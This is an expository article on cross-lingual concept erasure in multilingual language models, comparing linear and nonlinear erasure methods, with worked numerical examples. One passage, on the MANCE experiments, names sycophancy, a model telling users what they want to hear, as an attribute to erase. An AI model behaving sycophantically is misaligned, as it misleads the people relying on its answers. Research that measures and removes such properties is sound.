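# Cross-lingual concept erasure: does removing a property in one language remove it in others?

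## Multilingual representations and the question erasure asks

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes text in many languages. It turns each word or text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called its representation. Simple classifiers can often recover properties of the text from the representation alone, such as a word's part of speech or the gender of the person a biography describes. Concept erasure edits the vectors so that such a classifier can no longer recover one chosen property. In the cross-lingual version, researchers work out the edit from labelled text in one language (the source language) and apply it to vectors from another (the target language). If the edit removes the property there too, both languages encoded it in the same part of the vector space, whereas a property that survives was encoded at least partly elsewhere.

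### From text to one vector space

Much of the research uses multilingual BERT (mBERT), a Google model. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) describes it as a 12-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Its main training task is to fill in words hidden from the input. The input doesn't indicate its language, and nothing in the training explicitly rewards the model for giving a sentence and its translation similar vectors.

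The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary that all the languages share. Each token starts with a fixed vector. Each layer then recomputes that vector using the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The last layer outputs one vector of 768 numbers per token. To get a single vector for a whole text, researchers commonly average the token vectors. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) averages the last-layer vectors of every token in a paragraph. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) uses the final hidden state of the last layer.

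Transfer experiments suggest that these vectors share more than their length across languages, though the sharing is uneven. Pires and colleagues trained mBERT to tag parts of speech using labelled Urdu only, then tested it on Hindi, which uses a different script. It tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, but accuracy from English to Japanese was 49%. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found competitive transfer on five tasks covering 39 languages.

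Pires and colleagues also took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, computed the average vector from an English sentence to its German translation, and added that vector to each English sentence. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than half the time. So English and German occupy separate regions, but sentences are arranged in similar ways within the two regions.

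Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, made this more precise for 88 languages in XLM-R, a comparable model trained on 100 languages. For each language, they computed the average vector and the directions in which its vectors vary most. The median language had 335 such directions, out of 768 dimensions. After they shifted the languages to a common average, the regions they occupy nearly coincided. In layers six to eleven, the typical difference between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. The averages differ along axes that carry information about the language, such as its vocabulary. Other axes are language-neutral and carry information such as part of speech.

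These findings concern the space as a whole, whereas erasure examines one property at a time. Two languages can occupy almost the same 335-dimensional region while the model encodes gender along different directions for each.

### Attributes, probes and projections

An attribute is a labelled property, such as whether a biography describes a woman or a man. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the attribute from whether a weighted sum of the coordinates is above or below a threshold. The weights form a vector that points in the direction in which the probe's score changes fastest. A set of directions spans a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin.

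Projection removes a direction. If u is a vector of length one and x is a representation, then x·u measures how far x extends along u, and the edited representation is

x′ = x − (x·u)u.

Every edited vector has zero component along u and is unchanged in all perpendicular directions. To remove a subspace, one subtracts the vector's component along each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it. Removing a direction from a text's average vector gives the same result as removing it from each token vector and then averaging.

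The two-dimensional example below shows what can go wrong between languages. It uses invented numbers for biographies of two women and two men in each of two languages.

| Language | Person described | Original vectors | After removing the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | woman | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) |
| A | man | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) |
| B | woman | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (0, 1), (0, 2) |
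| B | man | (−2, −1), (−1, −2) | (0, −1), (0, −2) |

In language A, the first coordinate gives the gender and the second is irrelevant. A probe trained on A therefore predicts "woman" when the first coordinate is positive. Without retraining, it also classifies all four biographies in B correctly. This does not establish that the two languages encode gender in the same way.

Removing the first coordinate makes the women's and men's vectors in A identical, so no probe can do better than chance. In B, a new probe can use the second coordinate and again classify every vector correctly.

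The same happens in reverse. The best direction for B is the diagonal (1, 1), and a probe along it also classifies A perfectly. Removing the diagonal erases gender in B but leaves it fully recoverable in A. So the probes transfer both ways but the erasure doesn't transfer either way. This is because the two gender directions are 45 degrees apart, which is close enough for a probe along one to classify both languages, but removing one direction leaves part of the other intact.

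### Why removal is the stricter test

Gonen and colleagues found that gender probes in mBERT carried over between English, French and Spanish, but gender removal did not. Their explanation is that a probe needs only one direction that works in the second language, while erasure must remove every direction from which a new probe could recover the attribute.

This strictness makes a failed transfer weak evidence that two languages have nothing in common, since a new probe may need only a modest remnant of the property to detect it. A successful transfer can also be uninformative, because deleting enough directions removes every attribute in every language, along with most of what made the vectors useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that recent comparisons of erasure methods emphasize removing the target selectively rather than distorting the representation broadly.

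A probe can recover information that the model does not use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests for use in models of two languages by removing the directions that carry the answer to a task and measuring the model's own performance. The experiment compares directions estimated from the same language, from the other language, from a separately initialised model, and at random. If performance falls sharply when the directions come from the other language, the model uses those directions in both languages. The random directions show how much performance would fall after any removal of that size. Most cross-lingual erasure experiments instead train a new probe, which tests only whether the information is still there.

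### Why researchers want to know

One practical motive for studying cross-lingual erasure is the shortage of labeled data. Debiasing methods usually need texts labeled for the protected attribute, and Shao and colleagues point out that such labels are hard to obtain at scale, which is why most fairness studies have stuck to English. Even where labels exist, the imbalance between languages can be severe. One multilingual collection of tweets they use, labeled for the tweeters' demographics, has about 32,000 training examples in English and 800 in Portuguese. If an eraser trained on English data also worked in Portuguese, nobody would have to collect the missing labels.

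The other motive is scientific. How well an erasure carries over to other languages measures how much of an attribute's encoding the model shares across them. Gonen and colleagues say they use erasure to analyse gender directions, not to debias the model. The two motives lead to different readings of the same result. An eraser that removes half of the gender information in a new language is a poor debiasing tool but quite informative about the model.

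### Natural gender, grammatical gender and gender bias

Gender is a popular test attribute, and the word covers several properties that are easy to confuse.

Natural gender belongs to a person, and English expresses it mainly through pronouns and a few nouns such as "waitress". Grammatical gender belongs to nouns, including nouns for things, and typically affects the articles and adjectives around them. Spanish, French and German have grammatical gender. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) explain that English nouns mostly lack it and that Turkish has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns. To show how arbitrary the assignment is, they note that the word for "spoon" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. Gender bias is an association between one gender and a word that is neutral by definition. An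 association between "receptionist" and "she" is therefore a bias, but "brother" being closer to "man" than to "woman" is not, because "brother" is male by definition.

Word vectors mix these properties. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) measures Italian nouns along the direction from "lei" (she) to "lui" (he). The masculine "secolo" (century) scores +0.073 and the feminine "zuppa" (soup) scores −0.079, although soup presumably carries no gender stereotype. According to *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020), the grammatical effect is larger than the topical one. A measurement of "gender" in Italian or Spanish vectors may therefore mostly reflect grammatical gender.

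Grammatical gender and natural gender can be separated, at least roughly. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) estimates a grammatical direction in Spanish from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, then projects it out of the direction for natural gender. Masculine and feminine occupation words sit symmetrically around zero along the grammatical direction. Along the remaining direction, the feminine forms lean further to the feminine side than the masculine forms do to the masculine side, and this asymmetry is the bias. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) studies the grammatical direction in context-dependent vectors such as mBERT's.

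Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, found overlap in how Swedish, Danish and Dutch word vectors encode grammatical gender. But their classifier did far worse when they removed articles and similar cues from the training text, so much of the signal comes from the small words next to the noun, which differ between languages.

Erasure experiments differ in which of these properties they measure. The biography datasets use names and pronouns to label the natural gender of the person described, and allow only two values. A French or Spanish biography also expresses this gender through agreement on nouns and adjectives, which could give the model extra, language-specific ways to encode it. Tests that ask whether a model prefers "he" or "she" for an occupation measure bias. In *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias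 in Contextualized Representations*, Liang, Dufter and Schütze distinguish bias in the model from how a language marks gender. They treat Chinese as a language without gender marking, but a model can still be biased in it. Success on one of these measures gives little reason to expect success on another.

### Where the question came from

Concept erasure began with word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took ten English pairs such as "she" and "he", found that a single direction explained most of the variation in their differences, and projected it out of words that should be neutral while keeping the gender of words like "father". They credit Benjamin Schmidt with independent work that removed gender from the vectors altogether, and later erasure experiments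 are closer to his version. The first cross-lingual attempts, around 2020, aimed to reduce bias. Zhao and colleagues used word vectors that were trained separately and then aligned in one space; mapping Spanish onto already debiased English vectors lowered their bias score for Spanish from 0.0803 to 0.0665. The alignment step forces such languages together, whereas in mBERT any common gender direction has to emerge from training. Liang and colleagues applied a gender direction from English to Chinese in mBERT in 2020. Meanwhile, erasure was becoming a way to study models. *Beyond Accuracy* traces the line from INLP, which removes one probe direction after another, through amnesic probing, which checks how a model's behaviour changes after a removal, to LEACE, which computes a linear eraser in a single step. Gonen and colleagues applied INLP to the cross-lingual question in 2022. More recently,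 *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) uses LEACE to erase the language of the sentence, treating what remains as the language-agnostic part of the representation and what is removed as the language-specific part.

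## How the linear erasure methods work

The methods below all change a representation along a few chosen directions. They differ in how they choose the directions and how many they use. The number matters as much as the choice, because deleting enough directions removes every attribute.

A four-point example from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) is enough to show the differences. Each point is labelled + or −. Its first coordinate is 1 or −1, regardless of the label. Its second coordinate is the first plus 1 if the label is +, and the first minus 1 if the label is −.

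| Label | Vectors |
|---|---|
| + | (1, 2) and (−1, 0) |
| − | (1, 0) and (−1, −2) |

The first coordinate alone contains no information about the label, but subtracting it from the second gives the label exactly. A good eraser would remove the label and keep the first coordinate.

### Mean projection and SentenceDebias

Mean projection takes the average representation of each class and removes the direction from one average to the other. If the averages are μ₊ and μ₋, the direction is

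u = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

After the projection, the two averages are equal. In the example, the averages start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so u points straight up and the edit sets the second coordinate to zero. One + point and one − point move to (1, 0) and the other two move to (−1, 0), so no probe can separate the labels.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, developed the method as a single-step alternative to INLP. It removes n − 1 directions for an attribute with n classes. Its weakness is that a few extreme vectors can pull a class's average away from where most of the class lies. They describe a variant that uses the Tukey median, a many-dimensional counterpart of the ordinary median, and prove that it comes close to the best possible single projection in the worst case. The Tukey median takes too much computation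 in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean.

SentenceDebias takes pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, such as "he" swapped for "she", and computes a representation of each sentence. It then finds the principal components of the differences between the paired representations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the differences are largest, and projects out the top few. The method extends Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on ten pairs of words to sentences. It needs a list of word pairs but no labelled corpus, which is convenient in languages where labels are scarce.

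The drawback is that the directions depend on which pairs somebody thought of. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the difference vectors of ten such pairs from English word vectors, and a linear classifier could still separate male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP lowered the accuracy to 54.4%.

### INLP

INLP, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, lets a classifier find the directions:

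1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representations.
2. Project the representations so that this classifier's output no longer depends on them.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and repeat.

The classifier's weights form a matrix W, with one row for a binary attribute and usually one row per class otherwise. The rows span the rowspace, and Wx depends only on the part of x that lies in it. The nullspace is the set of vectors perpendicular to the rowspace, for which Wx = 0. If P_R is the projection onto the rowspace, then I − P_R is the projection onto the nullspace, so W(I − P_R)x = 0 for every x.

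Each new classifier is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so each round removes one dimension for a binary attribute. The implementation adds up the rowspace projections of all the classifiers and projects onto the nullspace of the sum, which is the intersection of their nullspaces. This avoids the rounding errors that would accumulate from multiplying hundreds of projection matrices.

The loop is supposed to end when no new classifier beats the majority baseline, but in practice the user sets the number of rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for word vectors and 300 for BERT's representations of biographies.

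The four points show why stopping is difficult. Suppose the classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the direction that separates the classes by the widest gap. Here that direction is (−1, 1), because the second coordinate minus the first separates the labels perfectly. Removing it projects the points onto the diagonal, with the + points at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the − points at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5).

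The four points now lie on a line with alternating labels, but the average positions of the two classes still differ. A new SVM puts its threshold in the middle and gets two of the four right, which is chance. A user who watches accuracy would stop here, although a threshold just below 1.5 gets three right. The SVM's loss is still below that of a constant guess, so a user who watches the loss would run another round. That round removes the diagonal as well and leaves all four points at the origin. So INLP either leaves some of the label behind or deletes everything, including the first coordinate, which never carried the label.

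According to Haghighatkhah and colleagues, an SVM's direction depends mainly on the points near the boundary between the classes. Removing that direction leaves the class averages apart, so INLP's next classifier can use the remaining difference. They say INLP needs 10 to 15 rounds to hide gender in English word vectors. With three classes of words (female, male and neutral), mean projection removed only two directions and lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.1%, about the same as INLP's 34.9%.

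The later rounds also have side effects. INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human similarity judgments from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after mean projection, so much of INLP's effect on the space comes from removing directions in general rather than from removing gender.

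Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their runs that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. The success of mean projection makes this doubtful. The number of rounds depends on the classifier and the stopping rule, so it is a poor estimate of how many dimensions a model uses for gender.

### SAL

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, replace the sequence of classifiers with one matrix calculation. Write each label as a vector z, for instance with one entry per class that is 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. After centring, which means subtracting the overall averages from x and z, compute the cross-covariance matrix

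Ω = (1/n) Σ x⁽ⁱ⁾ z⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the n training examples. Entry (i, j) tells how strongly coordinate i of the representation rises and falls with label entry j.

A singular value decomposition then factors the matrix as Ω = U S Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the representation space, and the columns of V are the matching directions in the label space. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values in descending order, each giving the covariance along one matched pair. SAL projects out the k directions in U with the largest singular values and keeps the rest, whereas factor analysis would normally keep those with the largest values. Shao and colleagues choose the smallest k for which the largest singular value exceeds the (k+1)th by a set factor.

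For a binary attribute there is only one direction to find. Let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. The cross-covariance is then

E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = p(1 − p)(μ_women − μ_men).

This matrix has a single column, so it has one nonzero singular value, and the first column of U points along the difference between the class averages. Using two label entries, one for women and one for men, adds a second column that is the negative of the first, so it adds no new direction. SAL with a binary attribute is therefore equivalent to mean projection, as Belrose and colleagues note. With m classes, the columns sum to zero, so there are at most m − 1 directions.

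One result seems to contradict this. When Shao and colleagues removed gender from English word vectors, a linear classifier remained perfectly accurate after they deleted the first direction, and its accuracy fell to 50.2% only after they deleted a second. This is probably because the data were not centred. If neither the vectors nor the two-entry labels are centred, the columns of Ω are the two class averages, scaled by the class shares, and these usually span a plane. The first direction is then roughly what the averages have in common, and the second is roughly the difference between them. Both directions would then have to be deleted even if gender occupied only one dimension.

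### When no linear probe can succeed

Belrose and colleagues proved exactly when a linear probe has nothing to work with. Let X be the representation and Z the label, written with one entry per class. The following conditions are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor b + Wx does better than the best constant prediction.
- Every class has the same average representation.
- The cross-covariance Σ_XZ between representation and label is zero.

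A convex loss, such as the ones used to train logistic regression and SVMs, has a curve that never bends downwards.

The last two conditions are equivalent. The covariance between coordinate i and class j equals P(Z = j)(E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]), so it is zero for all i and j exactly when every class average equals the overall average.

If all classes have the same average, no linear predictor can do better than a constant one. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least as high as the loss at that average output. When the class averages are equal, this output is the same for every class, so a predictor that always gives it does at least as well. If the averages differ, logistic regression can achieve a lower loss than the best constant predictor by shifting its weights slightly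 in the direction of the difference.

An affine edit x′ = Px + b therefore hides the attribute if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0. Mean projection meets this condition, and so does SAL when it removes every direction with a nonzero singular value. SentenceDebias meets it only if the difference between the class averages lies in the components it removes. INLP approaches the condition by trial and error.

The theorem applies only to the distribution that supplied the averages, so whether it extends to a second language depends on where that language's class averages lie. It also concerns loss rather than accuracy. Suppose one class sits at −2 and 2 on a line and the other at −1 and 1. The averages agree, so logistic regression returns a constant guess, yet a threshold at −1.5 classifies three of the four points correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures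 how often a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A linear score can still be informative by that measure when the averages are equal. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined linear guarding by accuracy, which is a different requirement.

### LEACE

Many edits satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, including the one that maps every vector to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least. "Least squares" refers to the quantity it minimises, the average squared distance E‖r(X) − X‖² between edited and original vectors, subject to the cross-covariance being zero afterwards. The solution is

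r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation. W is the whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of the square root of the covariance matrix Σ_XX, and W⁺ reverses it. P is the perpendicular projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. Read from right to left, the LEACE formula centres the vector, rescales the space so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, isolates the part that covaries with the attribute, returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector. Belrose and colleagues show that this formula minimises the squared distance under every norm that comes from an inner product, so the result does not depend on how one weights the coordinates.

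The formula is easier to read for a binary attribute. If δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ_XX is invertible, it becomes

r(x) = x − s(x)δ, with s(x) = δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹δ).

LEACE thus shifts each vector along the same line as mean projection, but by a different distance. Mean projection subtracts a vector's entire component along δ, including the part that comes from other properties correlated with that direction. LEACE uses those correlations to calculate how much to subtract.

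In the four-point example, the second coordinate minus the first equals the label. LEACE subtracts this difference from the second coordinate, which then equals the first.

| Edit | + points become | − points become | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 2 |
| INLP, one round | (1.5, 1.5), (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5), (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 3 |
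| LEACE | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 |

Mean projection and LEACE both erase the label completely and keep the first coordinate, but LEACE moves the points half as far, measured by squared distance. One round of INLP moves them least but does not erase the label completely.

Mean projection isn't the smallest edit, even though a perpendicular projection takes each point to the nearest point on a given plane. The theorem fixes only the direction that has to vanish, so the points can land on different planes, and LEACE uses the one that makes the edit smallest for the data. Its projection is oblique and can lengthen some vectors. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a model, the vectors sometimes grew without limit, and they had to mix in some of SAL's perpendicular projection to stop this.

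Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. Its text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Both methods remove all the linear information about part of speech, so SAL's additional loss comes from damage to other properties. A study that used only SAL would have overstated how much the model relies on part of speech.

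The comparison with INLP is less one-sided on fairness measures. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of English biographies and measured the TPR gap, the difference between women and men in how often a classifier correctly recognises their profession. LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 by removing a single direction, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. After they refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose back to 0.158. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, INLP with 300 classifiers cut the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

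Part of INLP's larger effect may come from its training data. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession. This pushes INLP to hide gender within professions, and the TPR gap also compares women and men within professions. Basic LEACE instead equalises the average representations of women and men across the whole dataset. SPLINCE, a newer relative of LEACE, also hides the attribute from linear probes but preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

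### The three methods in amnesic probing

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE by how well a model still predicts words after each removal. The experiments used BERT and English text annotated with each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (its dependency label), a fine-grained part-of-speech tag and a coarse one. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% of the words correctly. The numbers in brackets below are the results of removing the same number of random directions instead.

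| | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Directions removed, INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Directions removed, mean projection and LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Majority baseline, % | 11.4 | 13.2 | 31.8 |
| Probe accuracy before erasure, % | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Probe accuracy after INLP, % | 9.7 | 10.8 | 33.9 |
| Probe accuracy after mean projection, % | 14.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
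| Probe accuracy after LEACE, % | 14.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| Word prediction after INLP, % | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Word prediction after mean projection, % | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| Word prediction after LEACE, % | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

All three methods bring the probe's accuracy close to the majority baseline. INLP lowers it slightly further than the others on two of the three properties, but severely damages word prediction. For dependency labels, it removed 779 directions from a 768-dimensional space, so the directions must overlap, and BERT could hardly predict words afterwards. Removing the same number of random directions did even more harm, so we can't attribute INLP's effect on word prediction to the loss of dependency labels or fine tags. Coarse tags are the exception, because there INLP lowered word-prediction accuracy well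 below the random control.

With mean projection and LEACE, the random controls stay within half a point of the original 94.1%, while removing a property lowers the score by 4 to 29 points. This is good evidence that BERT uses all three properties to predict words.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the true labels back to the edited model. After mean projection or LEACE, word prediction recovered to 96–97% for every property. After INLP, it recovered to only 87.1% for dependency labels and 92.2% for fine tags, so INLP had destroyed information that the labels couldn't replace.

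The results come from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that other runs looked similar. Their attempt to reproduce the original 2021 amnesic probing experiments also suggests that INLP is sensitive to chance. In the original experiment on fine part-of-speech tags, word prediction accuracy was 12.3% after INLP and 56.5% after a random removal of matching size. In the new run, INLP needed more rounds, so the matching random removal was also larger, and it left accuracy lower than INLP did. The reproduction alone would therefore support the opposite conclusion about whether BERT uses these tags.

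Cross-lingual results from INLP need a random control of the same size for the same reason.

### What nonlinear probes can still find

None of these guarantees extends to nonlinear probes. In the example with one class at −2 and 2 and the other at −1 and 1, a probe that squares its input separates the classes perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recovering gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. An SVM with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so how much gender information is detected depends on the probe.

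Early attempts to erase nonlinear information used kernels, which implicitly map the vectors into a larger space where nonlinear patterns become linear. Shao and colleagues built a kernel version of SAL. According to Belrose and colleagues, kernel erasers tend to work against the kernel they were built with but poorly against others. They conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe and leave the rest of the representation intact, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

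Later methods edit each vector separately. *Shielded Representations* (2023) introduced IGBP, which trains a neural probe and moves each vector along the probe's gradient towards its decision boundary. This avoids INLP's steady loss of dimensions.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, add a constraint on where the vectors may go. They assume that representations of natural text occupy a curved region with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays in this region. For each vector, MANCE finds the main directions in which the nearest unedited representations vary. It then trains a neural probe for the attribute, keeps only the part of the probe's gradient that lies along these directions, and takes a step limited by the distance to the neighbours. It repeats the edit many times, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

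The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE to equalise the class averages. It then removes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread, the kind of signal the squaring probe uses. Finally, it runs the gradient loop.

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods on 13 language models and three attributes: gender, safety and sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). They allowed each method to lower accuracy on a related control task, such as predicting profession, by at most three percentage points. They then trained a new neural probe and measured how far its accuracy exceeded the majority baseline. The average excess was 18.6 points after LEACE, 13.8 after INLP, 9.4 after IGBP, 4.0 after Obliviator (previously the strongest nonlinear method) and 0.0 after MANCE++. Gender was the hardest attribute to erase, because it correlates with profession.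 When control-task accuracy could fall by at most one point, MANCE++ brought the gender probe to chance in only three of the 13 models. With a limit of five points, it did so in 12. Avitan and colleagues note that they used only one type of probe, a two-layer network, and that their results do not guarantee that the attribute is unrecoverable.

Better nonlinear erasure is of limited help in comparing languages. LEACE fitted to English gives one fixed matrix and offset that can be applied to French vectors, and the directions it removes can be compared with those removed by LEACE fitted to French. MANCE computes a different edit for each vector from its neighbours and the current probe, so it gives no single English gender subspace to apply to French.

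## When erasure carries over, and how the remainder is measured

The theorem about equal class averages in *LEACE* also gives an exact condition for an eraser fitted on one language to work in another.

### The condition for complete transfer

Let Σₛ be the cross-covariance between representations and labels in the source language, and Σₜ the same matrix in the target language. An edit with matrix P hides the attribute in the target language exactly when PΣₜ = 0, meaning that the null space of P contains every column of Σₜ.

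LEACE deletes no more than it must. If the source representations vary in every direction, the null space of a LEACE eraser fitted on them is exactly the column space of Σₛ, meaning its columns and all their weighted sums. So the eraser removes all the linear information in the target language if and only if

column space of Σₜ ⊆ column space of Σₛ.

For a binary attribute, each column space is a line along the difference between the two class averages, δₛ in the source language and δₜ in the target language. If δₛ and δₜ are parallel, erasure carries over completely, regardless of their lengths or signs. Otherwise, some difference between the class averages remains in the target language. If the direction from women to men were reversed in the target language, a probe trained on the source language would get nearly everything wrong, but the erasure would still be complete.

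With more than two classes, erasure can carry over from one language to another but not in reverse. German has three grammatical genders and French has two, so the averages for the German genders can span a plane, while those for the French genders span a line. If that line lies in the plane, an eraser fitted on German removes French gender completely, but an eraser fitted on French leaves part of German gender.

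The condition can hold even if the two languages occupy different regions of the space. Adding a constant vector to every French representation shifts the French class averages equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. The share of each class doesn't matter either, because for a binary attribute it only rescales the cross-covariance.

The choice of one-step method also makes little difference. On centred data, mean projection, SAL with every nonzero direction removed, and LEACE all have the same null space. Applying one of these projections to the output of another gives the same result as applying it to the original vectors, apart from a constant. A researcher can therefore convert a linear probe for one method's output into an equally accurate probe for another's. The choice matters more for a classifier trained before the edit, or for the later layers of the model, because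 these cannot adapt to the edited vectors. INLP differs because it usually removes many more directions, and some of these may happen to cover the target language's difference.

### Two tilted directions

To calculate how much of the property survives when the directions are close but not parallel, suppose that the two class averages lie 4 units apart in each language. The classes are equally common, and each is normally distributed around its average with variance 1 in every direction. Every probe has its threshold at the midpoint between the averages.

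A probe's accuracy is then Φ(h), where h is half the distance between the averages along the probe's direction and Φ(h) is the share of a standard normal distribution below h. The target language's own probe has h = 2 and scores 97.7%. The source probe picks up only the part of δₜ that lies along δₛ, so it scores Φ(2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between δₛ and δₜ. Erasure removes exactly that part, and a probe retrained on what is left scores Φ(2√(1 − c²)).

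| Cosine between the two directions | Source probe on the target language, % | Retrained probe after source-language erasure, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 97.7 |
| 0.5 | 84.1 | 95.8 |
| 0.8 | 94.5 | 88.5 |
| 0.95 | 97.1 | 73.4 |
| 0.99 | 97.6 | 61.1 |
| 1 | 97.7 | 50.0 |

Each language has a single gender direction here, and the two are 37 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.8). The source probe is only three points less accurate than the target language's own, yet a new probe still reaches 88.5% after erasure. Probes can therefore transfer well while erasure fails, even without a complicated encoding that spans dozens of dimensions.

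The two columns differ so much because the probe depends on the cosine of the angle and the remainder depends on its sine. For small angles, the cosine hardly changes, while the sine grows in proportion to the angle. A retrained probe would fall below 55% only if the directions were within 3.6 degrees of each other.

Real languages can be far enough apart for this to matter. *PRISM* (2026) estimates directions for steering how language models call external tools, separately in each of five languages. Portuguese and Spanish have the most similar directions in all three models tested, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.95. At those cosines, a retrained probe in the example would still reach between 73% and 87% accuracy, even though the two languages are closely related. This is only a rough guide, because these are not gender directions and real representations don't vary equally in all directions.

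A source-language probe can also fail on the target language even when source-language erasure would remove the attribute there completely. Suppose the two languages' directions are parallel, but every target-language vector is shifted by 4 units along them. With its original threshold, the source probe puts nearly all the target texts in one class and scores 51.1%. A researcher might conclude from this score that the languages have nothing in common. Centring each language on its own average before applying the probe avoids this problem, at least if the classes occur in the same proportions in both languages.

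### What each kind of encoding predicts

The table below gives the accuracy each kind of encoding would produce in four tests, under the same assumptions about distance and spread. In the shared case, every language has the same direction. In the partly shared case, 80% of the squared length of each language's class difference lies along a direction common to all languages, and the other 20% along a direction only that language uses. This makes the cosine between any two languages' directions 0.8. In the parallel case, the languages' directions are perpendicular.

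| Test in the target language | Shared, % | Partly shared, % | Parallel, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe from one source language | 97.7 | 94.5 | 50.0 |
| Retrained probe after erasure fitted on one source language | 50.0 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Retrained probe after erasure fitted on five other languages | 50.0 | 83.5 | 97.7 |
| Retrained probe after removal of the target's language-specific part alone | 97.7 | 96.3 | 50.0 |

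The last test, removing only the language-specific part, separates the hypotheses most clearly. If the encoding is shared, there is no such part to remove. If the encodings are parallel, they are entirely language-specific, so the test erases the attribute. If the encoding is partly shared, the removal does little damage and makes the languages more alike, so a frozen probe that uses only the common direction transfers with 96.3% accuracy instead of 94.5%. In practice, the language-specific directions are hard to find because sampling errors in the estimated averages also differ between languages.

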